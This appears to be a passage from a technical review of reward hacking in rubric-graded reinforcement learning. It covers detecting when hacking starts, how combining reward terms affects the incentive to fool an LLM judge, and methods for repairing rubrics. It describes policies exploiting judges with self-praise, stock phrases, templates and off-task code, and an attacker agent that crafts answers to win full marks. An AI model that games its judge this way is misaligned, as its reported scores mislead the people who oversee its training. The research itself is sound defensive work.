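
The agent detected hacking in all six runs. Its onset estimate was least accurate for the slow-spreading format bias, but even that fell within the range of reference onsets. The monitor missed hacking in three runs, and a version that could also see the total scores missed it in three. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in every run, but their onset estimates were less accurate overall. Comparing many steps seems to have mattered more than seeing the scores.

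In an earlier trial with a different model, the agent didn't make these comparisons. It looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the lexical run on VerInstruct and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. It correctly noticed that the final outputs were full of the favored wording but didn't check when that wording first became common. A useful training log therefore needs to keep outputs from intermediate steps as well as average scores.

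These results weaken the argument that detecting a shift requires separate terms. The agent found the onset from total scores and outputs alone, for about five cents per run. However, it was less reliable at identifying the cause. On the HealthBench run with the self-praise bias, a version of the agent built on another model estimated the onset at step 459, one step from the reference, but attributed the hacking to a formatting template instead of the self-praise bias.

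All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two CHERRL runs in which the policy never exploited the bias would be an obvious way to check. The planted shortcuts also left visible patterns in the text. When five members of Wang and colleagues' team labeled 120 outputs for a named shortcut, pairs of labelers gave the same label 85% of the time. If a judge accepts incomplete answers, there may be no comparable phrase or format to find.

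CHERRL's hidden scores would have made the agent's task easy, since one of the two terms measured only the planted bias. Real rubrics don't have a separate term for the judge's flaw. If self-praise fools the judge, the effect appears in the score for a legitimate term such as "explains the fix". Separate scores can show optimization moving from one term to another, but they can't distinguish honest from dishonest ways of satisfying the same term.

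### With and without a second reading

What a designer can learn therefore depends both on whether the log separates the terms and on whether stronger judges re-grade the judged ones.

| What the log records | Training judge only | Stronger judges re-grade the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Whether the reward rose | How much of the total gain was earned |
| Every output's mark on each term | Which terms rose, and how much each influenced the updates | Which terms contain false credit, and how much |

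Without re-grading, someone looking at the separate terms can suspect the wrong one. The largest rise may reflect real improvement, while a small rise in another term may be entirely false credit. A faulty judge can even affect a term it doesn't grade. This may have happened in the Lean translation experiments, where the lenient judge seems to have raised the compile rate.

A controlled test could measure how much the rule structure helps reveal the shift. Researchers would prepare training runs in which they already knew what had happened. In some, a weak judge would have inflated the score on one term. These runs should include ordinary judge errors as well as planted phrases. In the other runs, the policy would have made a large, real improvement on a judged term.

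Each auditor, either a person or an agent, would then receive one of the four kinds of record in the table. All auditors would have the same amount of time, and those with access to stronger judges would get the same number of verdicts. They would decide whether hacking had occurred, when it began and, if possible, which term was responsible. The researchers would count false alarms on the honest runs. They would also replace the judge for each term that an auditor blamed, train again, and check whether the reference score improved.

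If the rule structure reveals the shift by itself, auditors who see separate terms should outperform those who see only totals, even without stronger judges. If it hides the shift, seeing separate terms should give auditors no advantage, or should lead them to wrongly flag more genuine improvements. Separate terms may also help only when auditors can choose which ones to re-grade, in which case the structure would be useful mainly for deciding where to use a limited number of expensive verdicts.

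## Whether a different way of combining terms stops the shift

A designer who finds a weak judged term can change how the terms combine, so that fooling the judge earns less reward, or fix the term itself by replacing the judge or rewriting the criterion. Changing the combination rule mostly moves the optimization pressure or spreads it across terms. The judge still makes the same mistakes, and the policy can still learn to trigger them.

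### What a weighted sum lets a policy trade

Under a weighted sum, a policy can offset a loss on one term with a gain on another. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on expert-written rubrics, lists partial credit for confidently wrong answers among the predictable failures of simple rubric rewards.

In this example, a coding assistant produces eight outputs. Four pass the tests and four fail, and the judge accepts the explanations for two of the passing outputs and two of the failing ones. Tests and clarity are each scored 0 or 1, and the table gives the GRPO advantages under three rules for combining the two scores.

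| Output | Tests + clarity | Tests + clarity, clarity gated on tests | Tests × clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, explanation accepted | +1.41 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Passes, explanation rejected | 0 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Fails, explanation accepted | 0 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| Fails, explanation rejected | −1.41 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

Under the sum, broken code with an accepted explanation gets the same reward as working code with a rejected one. The gate and the product both prevent this, because they give broken code a negative advantage whatever the judge decides. Among outputs that pass the tests, however, only the judge's verdict affects the advantage. Acceptance raises it by 1.41 under the sum, 1.21 under the gate and 2.31 under the product. The product therefore removes the incentive to give up working code for the judge's approval, but it strengthens the incentive to fool the judge when the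 code works.

If all eight outputs in a group fail, the gate and the product give every output a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, whereas the sum reinforces whichever explanations of broken code the judge scores highly. If all eight pass, the three rules give identical advantages, so a gate does nothing in the groups where the shift toward the judge should be strongest. A gate therefore helps most on hard prompts and early in training, when more outputs fail.

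### Gates in training

Liu and colleagues found that moderate changes to the weight on length had little effect. They then gated the length term so that it gives a reward only if the response is both short enough and correct. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with standard GRPO and with their own method, GDPO, which normalizes each term separately.

| Training | AIME accuracy | Over-long AIME responses |
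|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated length | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ungated length | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the gate combined with GDPO left the model more accurate on AIME than before training, but it also led to more over-long responses. The increase was largest on AIME, possibly because the gate gives wrong answers no reward for being short and the model gets many AIME problems wrong. On the other four benchmarks, adding the gate to GRPO left accuracy unchanged or about a point lower, so the gate alone wasn't a clear improvement. It did make the weights more useful, since lowering the weight on the gated term from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long responses.

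Both terms in this experiment were program checks, and the length check was sound. If a judge had replaced the length check, the gate would have rewarded any correct answer the judge accepted, even if the judge was wrong to accept it.

A gate also needs a reliable first check. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 business-software tasks whose reward gives 25% of its weight to obeying the task's constraints, 60% to finding the best solution and 15% to keeping traceable records. A trial that fails any explicit constraint earns nothing for the last two. Leading models met every constraint in only 25.9% of trials, so the gate withheld most of the reward about three-quarters of the time. Partial credit for constraints still separates better failures from worse ones, and a policy in training would need that distinction.

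Rana and Ivanov tested their checks with two controls. On all 300 tasks, an agent that did nothing scored zero and a known correct solution scored full marks. Both controls take little effort, and running a do-nothing agent can reveal serious errors. On another benchmark's airline tasks, such agents passed 38% of the time.

### When a judge controls the gate

The examples so far use a program as the gate. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, let a judge control it. Their method watches for exploits during training and adds criteria that forbid them. If an output breaks any of these new criteria, its whole reward becomes zero:

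R = (share of all criteria met) × (1 if the output meets every anti-exploit criterion, otherwise 0)

In a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, failing one normally lowers the reward by 0.1, and a policy can make up the loss by meeting another. The veto prevents this trade-off. Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary averaging while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. InfoBench tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult general requests.

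| Reward | InfoBench | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, averaged in | 80.8 | 3.4 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, with veto | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| Same, but the judge has no reference answer | 77.4 | 4.4 |

The veto did better than averaging on both tests, but the last row shows its main risk. Normally the judge compares the policy's output with a good reference answer before deciding that it contains an exploit. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions with the reference answer and 67.1% without it. Removing the reference answer also lowered the InfoBench score below that of the fixed rubric. Li and colleagues warn that a wrong constraint does more harm under a veto, because a legitimate answer that breaks it loses its entire reward.

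### Why a minimum doesn't correct an inflated score

If the reward is the minimum of the terms, it rises only when the lowest reported score rises. Suppose an output scores 0.6 on tests and 0.9 for clarity, but a stock phrase has inflated the clarity score and stronger judges would give 0.5. The reward is 0.6, and inflating the clarity score further won't raise it, so the minimum limits the damage as long as the test score is the lower of the two.

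Using the minimum score as the reward doesn't correct a clarity score that the judge inflated because of a particular phrase. If the test score is 0.6 and the inflated clarity score is 0.9, making the explanation clearer doesn't raise the reward, because the test score is still the lowest. If removing the phrase lowers the clarity score to 0.5, the reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so training still favors the phrase. Once the test score rises above 0.9, clarity becomes the lowest score, and training again favors whatever raises the judge's score.

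Using the minimum can also put optimization pressure on the judge's score from the start, if that score is the lower one. If tests are at 0.9 and clarity is at 0.5, a phrase that lifts the clarity score to 0.8 raises the minimum by 0.3 but the average by only 0.15. A product falls between the two rules. The gain from raising one score is proportional to the other, so the same increase adds more to the reward when it goes to the lower score.

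A conjunction, which requires every judge to approve, can help more when the judges all score the same quality. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of unclear explanations. All three accept only 0.8% of them if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they make the same errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that combining reward models reduces over-optimization but that correlated errors can persist. Optimization would push the policy toward these shared errors, because only they still increase the reward.

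### Earlier attempts to limit a learned reward

Researchers had tried softer versions of these rules on reward models before rubrics became common. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes each score through a log-sigmoid function before adding the results. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the sum of two transformed scores is

log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) = log(σ(z₁) × σ(z₂))

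Adding the transformed scores therefore rewards outputs as a product would, and acts as a soft requirement that both scores be good. The function also flattens at high scores, so a policy gains little by inflating a score that is already high. Raising a score from −3 to 0 adds 2.36 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05.

This rule improved on a plain sum of two rewards. For policies that stayed close to the original model, most of the benefit seems to have come from the "both must be good" effect, because there was little reward hacking to prevent.

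*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* later used a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the estimated probability that the output would be preferred to a reference output. According to the paper, the bound makes training more stable. A bound can stop extreme scores from dominating, but it has no effect on a yes-or-no criterion, whose score is already 0 or 1.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues instead trained the policy to reach a target score and stay there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes its own two-stage version of the method. First, researchers train policies to maximize the reward and find the score beyond which ratings from a stronger "gold" model stop improving. Then they train again with that score as the target, using a weight that adjusts automatically to keep the policy's score near it.

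This rule is one of the few that can stop a policy from pushing a judged score into the range where the score is unreliable. However, the designer needs a reference score to find the target, and a policy could still reach the target dishonestly.

Later work often sets minimum levels for rewards instead of targets. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the policy maximizes one main reward while keeping the others above their minimums. If the judged term is one of the others, the policy has no incentive to raise it further once it clears its minimum, but if it is the main reward, the incentive to inflate it remains.

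### Normalizing each term separately

GDPO applies GRPO's advantage formula to each term separately instead of to the total reward. It then adds the results using the designer's weights and rescales these weighted sums across the whole training batch.

GDPO normalizes each term separately, which protects terms that would otherwise have little influence because their scores vary less. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format in 76.3% of cases after GRPO and 80.7% after GDPO. When trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, although its correctness score in training matched the score under GDPO.

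The disadvantage is that separate normalization magnifies rare verdicts. If the judge accepts a share p of the outputs in a group, each accepted output gets an advantage on that term of

√((1 − p) / p)

This is 1 when the judge accepts half the outputs and about 3.9 when it accepts one in 16. The formula doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right.

Suppose eight of 16 outputs pass the tests and the judge accepts only one explanation, from a failing output. With equal weights, standard GRPO gives that output the same advantage as each passing output, +0.88. With separate normalization, before the rescaling across the batch, it gets −1 for the tests and +3.87 for clarity, a total of +2.87, while each passing output gets only +0.74. One mistaken verdict has made broken code the most strongly reinforced output in the group. A rare verdict can have this much influence in any group under separate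 normalization, but in standard GRPO only when the other terms hardly vary. Lowering the judge's weight helps under separate normalization, because the weight no longer cancels.

Rubric rewards already standardize criteria separately. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, does this for each positive criterion, so a criterion that outputs rarely meet can have a large effect.

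*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates the terms further by keeping rubric scores out of the group average used for comparison and applying each verdict only to the reasoning step it concerns. The paper argues that a policy therefore can't raise an output's overall advantage by gaming the rubric. But a step that misleads the judge still gets too high a score, so the method limits the error's effect to that step without removing the error.

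### A direct comparison of three rules

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained the same models with a sum, a product and GDPO's separate normalization.

| Task and model | Sum | Product | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, DeepSeek 1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
| Science questions, Qwen 1.5B | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Science questions, Qwen 3B | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
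| Tool use, correct format, Qwen 3B | 64.4 | 88.2 | 93.8 |
| Tool use, correct calls, Qwen 3B | 27.8 | 33.7 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen 3B | 3.26 | 3.25 | 3.20 |

The science scores combine format and accuracy. The product did worst with the smaller Qwen model because that model used the required format in only 38% of cases on GPQA, a set of very hard questions, compared with 77% under the sum. A product gives no credit for the right format with a wrong answer, so a model that gets most questions wrong has little chance to learn the format.

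The last row matters most because its rewards came from learned models, while the other rows' rewards came from rules. The three combination methods gave almost identical results. On two further sets of helpfulness and safety prompts, their average scores differed by at most 0.01.

Liang and colleagues' own method did slightly better, with 3.41 on the same measure. It trains a separate branch of the model for each reward and blends the branches' predictions when generating text. This reduces competition between the rewards, but a branch can still learn to exploit a loophole in its reward.

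### Removing criteria at random

A designer can also change which rubric criteria count from one step to the next. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle version of a rubric. If that is right, constantly changing the version should help.

*Rubric Dropout* tests this idea with Qwen3 models trained on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a fixed rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the reference judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from the reference judge fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Answers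 late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

The remedy removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step but keeps at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 outputs for a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method requires no extra judging.

The paper's explanation concerns outputs that owe their lead to one criterion. Write u for an output's lead over its group's average, before dividing by the standard deviation. It is a sum of contributions, one from each criterion. If each criterion has a probability f of being dropped independently, then

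average lead = (1 − f)u

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared contributions)

Suppose two outputs each lead by 1, one from a single criterion and the other from ten criteria that contribute 0.1 each. When f is 0.5, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Dropout makes the reward for a single-criterion shortcut noisier, which should slow the policy's progress toward it, but the shortcut still raises the reward on average. The paper presents this as motivation for the method, not as an established mechanism.

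The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All figures except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600. False credit is expressed as a share of all criteria.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak reference score | Late reference score | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
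| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even with half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to step 600. But finding the peak requires a reference judge, which cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Dropout is therefore useful to designers who can't afford frequent audits. The reward on training prompts barely changed, and the advantage over the ordinary run lasted through two full passes over the data. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

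### What declined under the fixed rubric

At step 600, the largest differences were on criteria that ask for substance. In medicine, the reference judge accepted 31.3% of criteria on awareness of the user's context without dropout and 44.0% with half the criteria dropped. For communication criteria, the acceptance rates were 35.4% and 35.9%. In science, the acceptance rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for criteria asking for a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for those asking for an example.

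The paper concludes that scores on content-heavy criteria decay first under reward hacking. This is consistent with optimization shifting within the rubric, from criteria that need a different answer for every prompt to criteria that a template can satisfy. However, the figures come from a single checkpoint, so they show which criteria ended up lower but not which fell first.

### Criteria that say the same thing twice

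Independent dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same behavior. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the behavior goes unrewarded half the time.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, block dropout raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. The grouping isn't perfect. In one published example, two criteria covering the same fact, the peak age of an elbow injury, ended up in different groups.

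Most of these results come from single training runs, but scores can differ substantially between runs. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with the same independent dropout gave late scores of 23.1 and 26.2. That difference is larger than the 8B gain in medicine, and the lower score is no better than the 23.2 achieved without dropout. The paper compares block dropout with the lower-scoring run and reports a gain of 2.8 points. Averaging both runs of each method reduces the gain to about 0.9. The science result at 8B is more convincing because the difference is much larger and dropout also helped the smaller science models.

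### Putting more weight on criteria that vary

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, propose nearly the opposite. Their method, POW3R, evaluates with the human-assigned weights, but in training it gives more weight to criteria on which outputs to the same prompt get different verdicts, because the current policy can learn from those.

*RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version for comparison. If a share p of the outputs meets a criterion, its weight is multiplied by

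1 + 2p(1 − p)

The multiplier is 1.5 when half the outputs meet the criterion and 1 when all or none do. GRPO already gives more influence to criteria whose results vary more across outputs, since a term's influence depends on its standard deviation. A criterion met by eight of 16 outputs has about 2.1 times the influence of an equally weighted one met by 15 of 16. The multiplier raises that ratio to about 2.8.

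In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical experiment, POW3R did worse than no intervention. Its late reference score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary run, and its false credit was the highest of any run at 42.2%. POW3R's peak score of 31.0 was almost the same as the ordinary run's, so the loss came later in training. The paper suggests that POW3R concentrates pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. Verdicts vary both when a policy has half learned to meet a criterion and when it has half learned to game it, so the variance can't be used to tell the two apart.

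This experiment tested only part of POW3R. It left out the balancing of weights within each category of criteria, because the data had no category labels, and the smoothing of weights over time. It was also a single run, and the 1.2-point loss is smaller than the difference between the two identical dropout runs. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found the opposite ordering. Its own method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, which puts POW3R 0.9 points ahead of GRPO. POW3R may help a policy learn from a sound rubric and also exploit a weak one faster, but neither experiment tests both cases.

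### Repairing the criteria before training

None of these rules corrects the judge's mistakes. The most direct fix is a stronger judge, which greatly reduced false credit in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. But even a perfect judge can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the rubric or worded too loosely.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, try to find such gaps before the policy does. For each prompt, a set of language-model agents works through these steps:

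1. An attacker writes a bad answer designed to satisfy every criterion, and names its defect.
2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The cycle repeats up to seven times, stopping early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, a rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. Rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one set of prompts.

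Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. The rate for repaired rubrics fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing the bad answers.

They then trained three small models on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The closest competitor was the method from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Chasing the Tail* argues that over-optimization comes from failing to distinguish excellent answers from great ones, and it refines rubrics to make that distinction. On one model, its rubrics produced a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the repaired rubrics (40.0% against 39.6%), but a lower one after correcting for length (31.9% against 33.6%).

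Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since longer answers are a common exploit. Tracking a training score and a reference score through each run would test directly whether reward hacking fell. Their attacker also isn't the policy being trained. Lyu and colleagues found that which flaw a policy exploits depends on what it already tends to write, so using an attacker that writes differently may lead to repairs of flaws the policy would never have found and miss ones it will find. If the quality judge mistakes a good feature for a defect, the repaired rubric will penalize that feature.

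Advice also differs on how finely to split criteria. Yang and colleagues require each criterion to test a single thing, which should help with judges that accept half-met requirements. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* warns that splitting criteria too finely weakens the training signal, and recommends using the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

### Repairing the criteria during training

Designers can also wait until the policy exploits a weakness and then fix it. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the research agent DR Tulu was trained with new negative rules added as hacking behaviors appeared. *AMARIS* (2026) has a "defensive mode" that rewrites exploited wording and adds penalties, which get stronger if the same exploit returns. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) goes further and trains the rubric-writing model alongside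 the policy.

CARE provides the most detailed results. GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer for each prompt in advance. During training, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring output with that answer, because exploits are most likely to be among the top scores. If the output meets a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

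In one example, the task was to write a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, with a veto for anything else. No rule for combining the original terms would have caught the error, because the code satisfied the criterion as written.

Li and colleagues tracked how often a separate judge, Gemini 3 Pro, preferred the policy's answers to the reference answers over 300 training steps:

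| Training reward | Win rate over time |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | Peaked around step 100, then declined |
| Fixed rubric plus two general anti-exploit criteria | Declined after about step 220 |
| CARE, sharper criteria only | Peaked around step 200, then declined |
| CARE, exploit repair only | Fairly stable, but leveled off lower |
| CARE, both | Still rising at step 300, reaching 47% |

Exploit repair alone kept the win rate from falling, which is the best evidence here that removing weaknesses works. The full method produced a larger gain, but its sharper criteria draw on GPT-4.1's answers, so some of that gain may come from new information about what a good answer contains. Training the model directly to imitate those answers did less well, so copying can't explain all of the gain.

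Repairs also take time to have an effect, because a revised criterion applies only when its prompt comes up again, and one pass through the data took about 94 steps. In CHERRL, the environment with planted biases, some exploits were established within 70 to 90 steps, so a fast exploit could spread before the repaired criteria came into use.

Changing the rubric also makes the training score harder to interpret. CARE's training score dipped around steps 100 and 200, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to stricter criteria rather than worse answers. A designer who updates a rubric therefore needs a fixed set of criteria and a separate judge for comparison. Each new criterion also adds another judged term. The version of CARE that only sharpened criteria eventually declined. Li and colleagues think flaws accumulating in the rubric may be the reason, but they can't tell whether those flaws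 were in the original criteria or the added ones.
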